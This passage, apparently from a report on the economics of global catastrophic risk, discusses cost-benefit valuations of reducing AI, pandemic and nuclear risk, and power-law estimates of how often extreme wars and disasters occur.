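Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the $517 billion benefit to them alone would exceed the cost.

The margin is not large, and it depends on the assumed reduction in risk. The table compares the benefit under other assumptions with the same $400 billion cost.

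| Reduction in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 points | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.05 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $805 billion | 2 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

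If the package achieves half the assumed reduction, it fails the cost-benefit test on the cautious figures but passes on the department's main figure with a 3% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. At 0.5, the ratio of benefit to cost is well above five even on the cautious figures.

Both reductions are their own judgements. They defend the smaller one by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to consider whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but is not evidence for it. They acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they have.

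The benefit calculation doesn't use the 17% figure. The figure matters only because it makes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points look modest, at about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the true risk this decade were 0.1%, the package would have to eliminate it to produce the same benefit.

The cost estimate also rests partly on judgement. The items that Shulman and Thornley list add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up generously. About $299 billion of this is for pandemics, based largely on a federal budget request and the observatory's own cost estimate. The nuclear and AI work are each put at a round $10 billion. These two parts are cheap enough that they could easily pass a cost-benefit test while some of the pandemic spending failed, or the reverse, so a treasury would do better to assess each part separately. Some of the pandemic spending is also easier to justify because it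 would pay for itself by preventing outbreaks the size of Covid-19.

### Jones on spending to reduce AI risk

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of life and asks how large a budget it could justify. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person.

That is more than annual output per person in the United States, about $85,000. Such a large payment can make sense because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty or more. If the danger will arrive within ten to twenty years, people could spread the cost over that time and pay roughly 5% to 10% of their income each year.

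Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones gives the comparison little weight, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount. But it shows that a rich country will accept a loss of that size when people believe their lives are in danger.

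His model has one representative person, who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, usually ten years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending x lowers the probability of catastrophe according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and a measures how well spending works. In the baseline case the initial risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an amount equal to a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

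With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, or to 7.2% if instead spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%.

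Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. The runs with zero spending were generally those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, more than the $100,000 that people would pay to remove the whole 1% risk. Yet this spending would remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones, in the March 2025 version, measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one. Counting all ten years would make the best level of spending zero in the baseline case.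 The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably much too high for the inputs Jones chose.

Large budgets could still be justified if the risk were higher or spending worked better. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so at $10 million per life it has to lower the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk by about 0.03 points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion, about 0.14% of GDP over the decade, to lower it by at least 0.1 points, whereas in Jones's baseline the same sum would lower it by about 0.005. The comparison is loose because Jones considers only AI, but a twentyfold difference matters more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $12 million. Jones picked a wide range for effectiveness to reflect the uncertainty, and Shulman and Thornley judged what a particular list of projects might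 do, so neither estimate comes from data.

### When everyone is at risk at once

Wage studies measure small risks to individual workers, whose families, employers and country will carry on if they die. It isn't obvious that the resulting price applies when billions of people could die together. For someone whose present risk of death is low, Martin and Pindyck write the value of a statistical life as approximately

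VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / u′(w).

Here w is the person's wealth, u(w) is the person's well-being while alive, and v(w) is the value placed on the outcome if the person dies, including the money's benefit to heirs. The numerator is the value lost if the person dies, and u′(w) is how much an extra dollar adds to the person's well-being while alive.

The formula suggests that the usual price could be too high or too low. As people give up more of their wealth, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so they will pay less for a further reduction in risk. But extinction leaves no heirs, which lowers v(w) and makes avoiding death worth more than it is in a wage study. The manner of death may also matter. The Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman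 and Thornley think the same applies to famine after a nuclear war.

People's limited wealth greatly restricts what they can pay to avoid a high risk of death. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier and colleagues that used the health spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million. The study estimated that the same people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, because they could not afford much more. A similar limit applies to the whole country. At the values that agencies use, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, while the country's output over the next forty years has a present value of about $800 trillion. Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up the values of individual lives overstates what society would pay when very many lives are at stake.

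This objection largely doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's package. It would lower each American's risk of death by about one in 18,000 per year, which is smaller than the changes economists often ask people about, and most Americans could afford the cost of about $120 per person per year. Jones's 1% risk is much larger, and the payments come closer to the limits of people's income. He allows for this by assuming that each extra dollar is a greater loss as spending rises, but his estimate of what people will pay still starts from a figure taken from much smaller risks.

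The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. With the 0.1-point reduction and 7% discounting, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even at about $4.3 million per life, so it would fail at the lower figure from soldiers' re-enlistment. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the package passes at any value above about $900,000.

Martin and Pindyck did a similar check for pandemics. They valued a life at seven times lifetime consumption and found that society should be willing to give up around 10% of consumption permanently to eliminate pandemics like the one in 1918, if one comes every fifty years on average. When they cut the multiple to two or three and allowed for a higher risk, the figure was still 4% to 9%, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. These sums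 are the most that eliminating pandemics would be worth, and the cost of reducing the risk could be far lower.

### Several catastrophes, one income

A government that valued each catastrophe separately could promise the same money several times. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a project that passes a cost-benefit test by itself can still be a mistake when combined with others that also pass.

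Suppose a plague and a war will each halve future consumption unless the government prevents them. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one if the other were still going to happen. They would give up only 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because sacrifices hurt more as people become poorer. Suppose also that each disaster costs 35% of consumption to prevent. Considered separately, each project is worth doing, since 40% is more than 35%. But once people have paid to prevent the plague, preventing the war is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it would cost, so the best policy is to prevent only one of them.

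Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. Without the war, preventing the plague would be worth only 33% of consumption. The war makes people poorer, so they have more reason to avoid a further loss.

Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven threats, using rough figures that they call largely illustrative. The benefit of preventing each threat exceeded the cost, but preventing all seven was not the best choice. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy left out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With strong aversion, it included the climate catastrophe and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Choosing the projects with the best ratios of benefit to cost does not reliably produce the best combination.

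The effect is weak when the projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's package costs so little of national income that the ordinary test is a reasonable guide. If separate programmes for AI, pandemics and nuclear war each took several percent of GDP, a treasury would have to choose among them together rather than test each one alone. Many modest programmes can create the same problem. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing each of a large number of small threats is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, yet the government should stop after seventeen.

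### A minister's case that extinction is different

All of these calculations treat a global catastrophe as the sum of many deaths. Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving minister in the Australian government, argued in a May 2026 lecture that this approach is incomplete because extinction differs from recessions, wars and pandemics in structure as well as scale. Societies can recover from those events, but not from extinction (*The economics of human extinction*, Australian Treasury, 2026).

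Leigh makes the point with a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−rt) u(c(t)) S(t) dt.

W is the expected total of people's welfare over all future time. Welfare at each moment depends on consumption, c(t), and later welfare counts for less at the discount rate r. The survival term, S(t), equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Consumption drops in an ordinary disaster and later recovers, but extinction reduces S(t) to 0 permanently, so all the welfare that would have followed is lost and nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

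The formula places a recession and the end of humanity in the same sum, so extinction can be compared with other disasters. Leigh defends cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way of thinking about the loss. An analyst can value a recession from its depth and duration, but has to estimate the worth of the whole future to value extinction.

For the person who dies, death is like an extinction, because their welfare stops and never recovers. The value of a statistical life already includes this loss, so if only people now alive matter, their individual values capture most of what the survival term adds. The structural difference becomes important once people who do not yet exist also count.

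Leigh thinks the lives of people who might be born in the future should count. He describes Derek Parfit's distinction between the total view, on which additional happy lives make the world better, and person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but never being born harms nobody. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and notes that citizens and policymakers often talk about being good ancestors.

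If future people are counted, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists often use 3% to 5% a year. Leigh observes that at 5%, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in five hundred years, a conclusion few people would accept. A much lower rate again produces the enormous totals that made longtermist figures so hard for governments to use. Leigh doesn't propose a rate for lives. He uses results such as Jones's, quoting the figure of more than 8% of GDP, to argue that governments should spend more even if future generations count for nothing. The case for spending on behalf of people now alive is stronger if it rests on Shulman and Thornley's cheaper package.

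Leigh also proposes that governments assess how any powerful new technology changes the chance of extinction, alongside its effects on jobs and growth. He says a country that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would have done much worse than its national accounts showed.

### What the count leaves out

Shulman and Thornley's total counts only American lives, so it leaves out most of the benefit to people now alive. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, and fewer than 4% of them are American. Shulman and Thornley mention that the U.S. government has counted harm to foreigners when estimating the cost of carbon emissions, and could do so here. A project that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries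 might find it worthwhile if they shared the cost.

Counting everyone alive would still leave out future people. This reverses Parfit's judgement that the step from 99% of humanity dying to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%. In a world of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people takes 7.92 billion lives, and one that kills everyone takes 80 million more. If each life has the same value and nobody else counts, going from peace to 99% is 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%. A government that counted only present lives would therefore see little difference between the two wars.

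A government that counted only the lives of people now alive would have little reason to build refuges, which are large, well-supplied shelters whose occupants could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose a refuge would save 10,000 people who would otherwise die, and the chance of needing it this decade is 1.85%. It would save 185 lives in expectation, worth about $1.3 billion at $7 million each, or $660 million after ten years' discounting at 7%. The calculated benefit is the same whether billions of people survive outside or the 10,000 are the last humans alive. Refuges would have to be very cheap to pass a cost-benefit test on these terms. A longtermist would value them mainly for the future generations that the survivors could make possible, which the calculation omits.

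Shulman and Thornley suggest a way to bring some of that benefit back. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. In one precedent, the U.S. Department of Justice assessed rules on access to public buildings partly by considering what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of, say, $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to raise the actual figure by persuading people, rather than press governments to spend beyond it.

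One objection is that people who care about others also care about the costs those others bear, so counting only their concern for the benefits would inflate the total. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations would not have to pay for refuges built today. Counting future generations through present citizens' concern for them also lets present citizens decide how much protection to buy for the future.

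Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on present lives, together with this extra willingness to pay, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. One reason is that the most effective measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Another is that measures against the same danger make each other less useful. In an invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and an early-detection observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

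The example shows how returns can diminish, though not how quickly they do in practice. It also covers only measures that prevent the same catastrophe, and a longtermist might still think the last quarter of a point was worth a great deal. The two policies would also divide a fixed budget differently. On Ord's estimates, few full-scale nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes, so preventing nuclear war does much more for people now alive than for humanity's long-term survival. A longtermist government would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

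## Estimating extreme disasters from smaller ones

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's probabilities, which are one philosopher's considered judgements. Nobody can check them against past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. But there are long records of smaller disasters, and the sizes of wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks seem to follow regular patterns. If a pattern continues beyond the largest event so far, an analyst can use it to estimate how often much larger events will happen.

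### Fitting a power law

The pattern that Hanson uses is a power law. In a given period, the chance of an event whose severity S is greater than s is

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α).

The constant k reflects how common the events are overall, and the power α determines how quickly they become rarer with size. Raising the size threshold tenfold always divides the chance of exceeding it by 10^α, whether from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 or from 1 million to 10 million. Events above the higher threshold are a tenth as common as those above the lower one if α is 1, and 39% as common if α is 0.41, Hanson's figure for war deaths.

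Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log P = log k − α log s,

which is a straight line with a slope of −α. To find the slope, an analyst ranks past wars by size and plots the share of wars deadlier than each one against its death toll, using logarithmic scales on both axes.

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed this regularity in the 1940s. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) gives his counts for 1820 to 1945: 188 conflicts with roughly 1,000 deaths, 63 with 10,000, 24 with 100,000, 5 with a million, and the two world wars with 10 million. Cederman plotted interstate wars from 1820 to 1997 and got a nearly straight line with a slope of −0.41.

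Drawing a line through points on a graph can give a badly wrong answer. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated artificial data with a true α of 1.5 and tried several common methods on it. Lines through histograms gave values between 0.2 and 0.5. Lines through cumulative plots like Cederman's did much better, at about 1.4 to 1.6. The method they recommend skips the graph and uses

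α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

where x_min is the size above which the power law seems to hold and the sum covers the n events larger than that. Take three imaginary wars that killed 2,000, 5,000 and 100,000 people, with x_min set at 1,000. The logarithms of 2, 5 and 100 add up to 6.9, so α is 3/6.9, or 0.43. The standard error is roughly α/√n, here 0.25, so three wars reveal very little about α.

Many papers report an exponent that describes the probability of each exact size instead of the chance of exceeding it. This exponent is one larger than α, so a published value of 1.53 for wars means an α of 0.53 in Hanson's formula.

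### Which sizes do the most harm

Suppose that 100 wars each kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. With α at 0.41, about 39 wars will kill between 10,000 and 100,000. Each of these larger wars kills about ten times as many people, so together they cause 3.9 times as many deaths as the smaller ones. In general, each tenfold larger band has 10^(1−α) times the expected deaths of the band below. For terrorist attacks Hanson gives an α of 1.4, so each band has only 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, times the expected deaths of the band below.

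| Size of event, relative to the smallest band | Wars (α = 0.41): number | Wars: expected deaths | Terrorism (α = 1.4): number | Terrorism: expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 39 | 3.9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 59 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

(The deaths are relative to the smallest band for each hazard.)

Hanson wants governments that worry about small wars to worry more about vast ones, because most of the expected deaths from war come from the vast ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to terrorism, where most of the expected deaths come from small attacks. If α is exactly 1, every size band contributes equally to expected deaths.

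The historical records are consistent with the arithmetic. The widely used Correlates of War database attributes 16.6 million battle deaths to the Second World War, nearly five times the total for all 38 interstate wars it lists since 1946. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's terrorism data cover 9,101 attacks between 1968 and 2006, and the deadliest killed 2,749 people, only about 7% of all deaths from those attacks.

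Hanson groups earthquakes, hurricanes and some epidemic diseases with wars, and floods and tornadoes with terrorism. The result can depend on the measure used. Earthquakes have an α of about 1 for the energy they release but 0.41 for the deaths they cause, so deaths are more concentrated in the largest earthquakes than energy is. Hanson suggests that the difference may arise because large shocks also cause societies to break down, though there could be another explanation.

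The result also depends on what counts as one event. According to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), the sizes of incidents within a single war also roughly follow a power law, with an α of around 1.5. A defence ministry would conclude that small events do most of the harm if it counted incidents, but that large ones do if it grouped the same deaths by war. Whole wars are the better unit here, because a connected chain of events can cause an existential catastrophe even if no single battle could.

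An estimate of expected deaths is not enough to set a budget. As Nordhaus pointed out in discussing the dismal theorem, a large expected loss justifies spending only if the spending would reduce that loss.

### Capping the toll at the world's population

When α is below 1, each band adds more expected deaths than the one before, so the expected toll of a war is infinite. This infinity is easier to deal with than the one in the dismal theorem, because a war's death toll can't exceed the world's population.

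With α at 0.41, raising the cap on a war's death toll from 10 million to 8 billion makes the expected toll about fifty times as large. If the power law holds up to the higher cap and then stops abruptly, 59% of the expected deaths come from wars that kill everyone, and another 30% from wars that kill between a tenth of humanity and all of it. About 90% of the estimate therefore comes from wars deadlier than any on record.

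Hanson considers two ways of imposing the cap. In both, S is the severity that the power law describes, T is the total population and D is the number of people who die. The abrupt version is

D = min(S, T).

(The 2007 text has "max" where the explanation beside it clearly describes a minimum. A maximum would mean that every disaster killed at least the whole population.) Using a curve fitted to war deaths, Hanson gets a chance of roughly one in a thousand each year that an event kills everyone, or almost 10% over a century.

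The smoother version is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

For small disasters, deaths (D) almost equal severity (S), so the usual power law still holds. For larger ones, deaths fall increasingly short of severity. In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster with a severity of 8 billion would kill 4 billion, and one ten times as severe would leave about 730 million alive. Leaving fewer than 100 survivors would take a severity about 80 million times the world's population. Hanson's estimate of the yearly chance that a disaster kills everyone drops to less than one in three million, and the chance that one leaves fewer than 100 people, which he assumes would also doom humanity, is one in 500,000.

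These two smooth-cutoff figures are consistent with each other, but they imply about three in a thousand for the abrupt cutoff, so Hanson's estimate of one in a thousand is very rough. With either estimate, the choice of cutoff changes the risk of extinction by a factor of at least 500. We can't use past wars to choose between the cutoffs, because the two versions are nearly identical for every war that has happened.

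The abrupt cutoff assumes that people differ little in their ability to survive, so a strong enough disaster kills them all. The smooth cutoff assumes that they differ a great deal, because some are remote, well supplied, healthy or protected by armies. Refuges are much more useful in the second case. If people differ little, a disaster will almost never leave a population near the minimum needed for recovery, so Hanson sees little point in preparing for that situation rather than trying to prevent large disasters altogether.

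### Rival curves

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of an event's size follows a bell curve. On a log-log plot, the distribution bends gently downwards, though the bend can be too slight to see over a limited range. It keeps bending beyond that range, so giant events are rarer under a lognormal than under a power law. Hanson acknowledged this alternative but said that resolving the dispute was beyond the scope of the chapter. He used the power law as a reference case, saying that people should worry less about hazards whose largest events are rarer than it predicts and more about those whose largest events are more common.

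Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested whether 24 data sets followed a power law. They fitted a power law to each one, generated many artificial data sets from the fitted law, and checked how often the artificial data fitted worse than the real data. They rejected the power law if this happened in 10% of cases or fewer. They then compared the power law directly with the lognormal and other curves.

Of the 24 data sets, 17 passed the first test for a power law. These included wars and terrorist attacks, but a lognormal distribution was also plausible for both wars and attacks. Only one data set, word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, gave the power law truly convincing support. The plain power law failed for Californian earthquakes, measured by how strongly the ground moved. A version in which the largest events become rare much faster fitted far better. Extending the plain power law would have predicted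 too many giant earthquakes.

Passing the test for a power law means little when there are few events. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew artificial samples from lognormal and exponential distributions, and samples of 100 or fewer usually passed anyway. Their data on wars included only about 70 that were large enough to use. They also warn that curves that look the same over the range of the data can lead to enormously different conclusions about rare events such as major earthquakes and meteor impacts.

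Estimates of α for wars nonetheless agree fairly well. The table converts them all to Hanson's form.

| Source | Wars covered | α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cederman | Interstate wars, 1820–1997 | 0.41 |
| Clauset, Shalizi and Newman | 115 wars, 1816–1980, by deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| *Fat tailed distributions* | Conflicts, 1946–2008 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| *Fat tailed distributions* | Wars, 1816–2007 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
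| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |

The middle two come from *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016), which also finds an α of about 0.5 for earthquake deaths and 0.65 for storm deaths. The last comes from Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) and uses only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, because smaller wars don't follow the line as well. González-Val's *War Size Distribution* (2014) likewise found values below 1 in every sample he tried.

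*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, is the newest study of whole wars. It keeps the 0.53 estimate for interstate wars but finds that civil wars don't follow the same law. Very large civil wars tend to become less intense from one year to the next, so there are fewer enormous ones than the line for interstate wars would predict. Combining the two kinds of war to get a bigger sample could therefore hide this difference.

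All of these estimates are well below Hanson's 1.4 for terrorism, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also got 1.4 ± 0.2 for terrorism. The contrast between war and terrorism is reliable for events of the sizes already seen. Within that range, large interstate wars kill more people in total than small ones, whether a power law or a lognormal fits best.

### Wars larger than any on record

Clauset calculates a 43% chance that any hundred years will include at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A war of that size is just within the range of the data. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports that he estimates a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, sixty times as many as in the Second World War, and a 5% chance of one within 400 years.

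Clauset's line implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,700 for a war with 8 billion battle deaths. Moving α by one standard error in either direction changes this to 1 in 2,200 or 1 in 15,000. That is a sevenfold range even if the line is the right curve and holds all the way to 8 billion deaths.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar result in the book *Only the Dead*. Clare (2022) reports in *How bad could a war get?* that, under Braumoeller's curve, any new war has a 1-in-200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a war starts every two years, the chance of an extinction war by 2100 is about 1.2%.

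Other choices give very different answers. *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, a discussion among effective altruists, describes a power law fitted only to the 33 years between 1400 and 2000 in which conflict killed the largest share of the world's population.

| Method | Yearly chance that war kills everyone |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson's abrupt cutoff | 1 in 1,000 |
| Clauset's line, extended to 8 billion | 1 in 5,700 |
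| Braumoeller's curve, one war every two years | 1 in 6,700 |
| Hanson's smooth cutoff | Less than 1 in 3 million |
| The 33 deadliest years | 1 in 5.8 billion |

The last estimate probably goes too far. Counting by year splits a long war into several smaller events, and some of the 33 years presumably belong to the same wars, so they aren't 33 independent observations. But it makes sense to concentrate on the deadliest years, because the extreme end of the curve matters most for extinction. If a finance ministry based its estimate on any one row of this table, its budget would depend on which method it chose.

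There may be a limit on how large a war can get. Arden Koehler, one of Clare's critics, objected that people would be unlikely to go on fighting after 90% of the population was dead. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky suggest two reasons why enormous wars might be rarer than a power law predicts. Public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and the diplomacy and logistics may become too complicated to manage. Clare discusses both explanations but finds neither fully convincing.

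The weapons available also used to limit how many people a war could kill. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but its armies could not threaten the rest of the world. Clare argues that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons have weakened or removed this limit. That makes a war that causes human extinction possible, but it doesn't show that extending the trend fitted to past wars gives its probability. Koehler's objection is also weaker against weapons that could do most of the killing before anyone had a chance to stop fighting.

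Using battle deaths creates an error in the other direction. The databases mostly leave out civilians, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer than 8 billion battle deaths. The Korean War has 910,084 recorded battle deaths, but deaths from famine could bring its total to 5 or 6 million. If an extinction war had a similar ratio of total deaths to battle deaths, its estimated probability from Clauset's line would be about two and a half times as high.

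### Whether the past still applies

Extending the line also assumes that the causes of war have stayed much the same. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with more than 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. This decline could be due to chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch with no more large wars than the period from 1940 to 2003. The current pattern would have to last about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation.

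Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, dispute this. They measure deaths as a share of world population, include civil wars, and test 1950 as well as 1945 as the possible turning point. With 1945 they still can't rule out that nothing has changed, but with 1950 they can for a wide range of war sizes. The later date changes the result because it puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, two of the deadliest wars since 1816, in the earlier period. The result is fragile because it depends on where two wars fall, although other researchers who searched for turning points without choosing a date in advance also found evidence for one around 1950.

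Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because doing so implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Spagat and van Weezel reply that deaths per person are the right measure of an average person's risk, and they accept that this risk could have fallen while the absolute sizes of wars stayed the same.

Spagat and van Weezel agree with Clauset that there is too little data on the very largest wars to draw a firm conclusion. They add that failing to find a change doesn't mean there was none. For example, no war since 1945 has come close to 5 million battle deaths. That would be expected if wars above that size had become almost impossible, but it is also consistent with an unchanged risk.

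Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb compiled a longer record, covering 565 wars going back to Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they report no trend in the number of large wars over the last five centuries. Spagat and van Weezel point out that other researchers can't check this because Cirillo and Taleb have refused to share the data, and that a change affecting only the last 65 wars could easily go undetected when they are analyzed with the 500 before them.

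Estimating the risk from terrorism involves the same difficulty. The reassuring α of 1.4 comes from attacks between 1968 and 2006. If a small group could make a contagious pathogen, the number of deaths would depend on how the disease spread, so past bombings would be a poor guide.

### Events that lie off the curve

Most of these doubts suggest that the line predicts too many giant events, but it can also predict too few. The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon-kings" for events far larger than a power law fitted to the rest would predict. In a well-known example, the populations of other French cities lie close to a power law, but Paris is several times larger than that law predicts.

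Sornette argues that dragon-kings have causes that don't operate in smaller events, such as a feedback that starts only past some threshold. An analyst with records of every French city except Paris could fit a distribution to their populations perfectly and still not infer that Paris exists. For the same reason, a good fit to small disasters can't rule out a much larger kind of disaster.

Clauset's power law passed its test comfortably with both world wars included, although they were far deadlier than any other war in Spagat and van Weezel's data. They killed 499 and 781 people per 100,000 of world population, while the next deadliest, the American Civil War, killed 52. Gaps like this are common at the top of a power law with a low α. A full-scale nuclear war might not follow the same power law. Past wars became large over years as states raised armies and joined in, whereas missiles could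 destroy many cities within hours. The frequency of such a war might depend more on false alarms and launch procedures than on anything that determined the sizes of wars since 1823.

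## How small emergencies grow into global ones

Estimating or reducing the chance that a false alarm starts a nuclear war requires tracing how a faulty warning could lead to a launch, and a launch to a nuclear exchange. If other global disasters also begin as limited events, preventing or containing those events lowers the risk of global disaster.

Escalation makes small events more worth preventing. Suppose a local outbreak will kill 100 people and has a one-in-10,000 chance of growing into a pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected loss is roughly

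100 + (10,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 1,100 deaths.

A health ministry that counted only the usual toll of 100 would miss ten-elevenths of the benefit of stopping the outbreak.

The argument works only if the extreme disaster passes through a small stage in which people have time to act. It also depends on which small events a policy prevents. A programme could halve the number of outbreaks and leave the risk of a pandemic almost unchanged if it stopped only diseases that spread too slowly to go far.

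### Prevention, response and resilience

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence that a danger must get past to cause extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from reaching a global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Terrorists who release an engineered virus have got past prevention. The virus gets past response if it spreads faster than health services can contain it. To kill everyone directly, it would also have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a shelter.

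The probability of extinction is then

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If each layer fails one time in ten, the result is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Halving the failure rate of response, to one in twenty, gives

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/2,000.

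Halving the failure rate of prevention or resilience instead would have exactly the same effect.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare improvements to layers that start from different failure rates. Suppose prevention fails 50% of the time and response 10%. Cutting prevention's failure rate by five points lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth, while the same cut to response's failure rate halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking how many times a budget could halve each layer's failure rate.

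How much an emergency response can achieve depends on how the damage grows. When a large asteroid hits, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and money does more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on response. A nuclear war grows in very few steps, because a handful of people can order a launch. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step could stop the war. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so there are many more chances to intervene, and the early ones are the most valuable. If cases double every week, a government that acts three weeks sooner faces an eighth as many. A long incubation period can delay detection by weeks, and mistrust between governments can delay the response further.

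### When the defences fail together

The one-in-a-thousand figure is correct only if a failure in one layer doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The formula allows for such connections, because g and e are the failure rates of response and resilience once the earlier defences have failed. An official who instead multiplies each layer's overall failure rate can get a badly wrong answer.

Suppose conditions are ordinary 90% of the time, and each layer then fails 5% of the time. During the other 10%, the major powers are in conflict and each layer fails 55% of the time. Every layer still has an overall failure rate of 10%:

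(0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.55) = 0.10.

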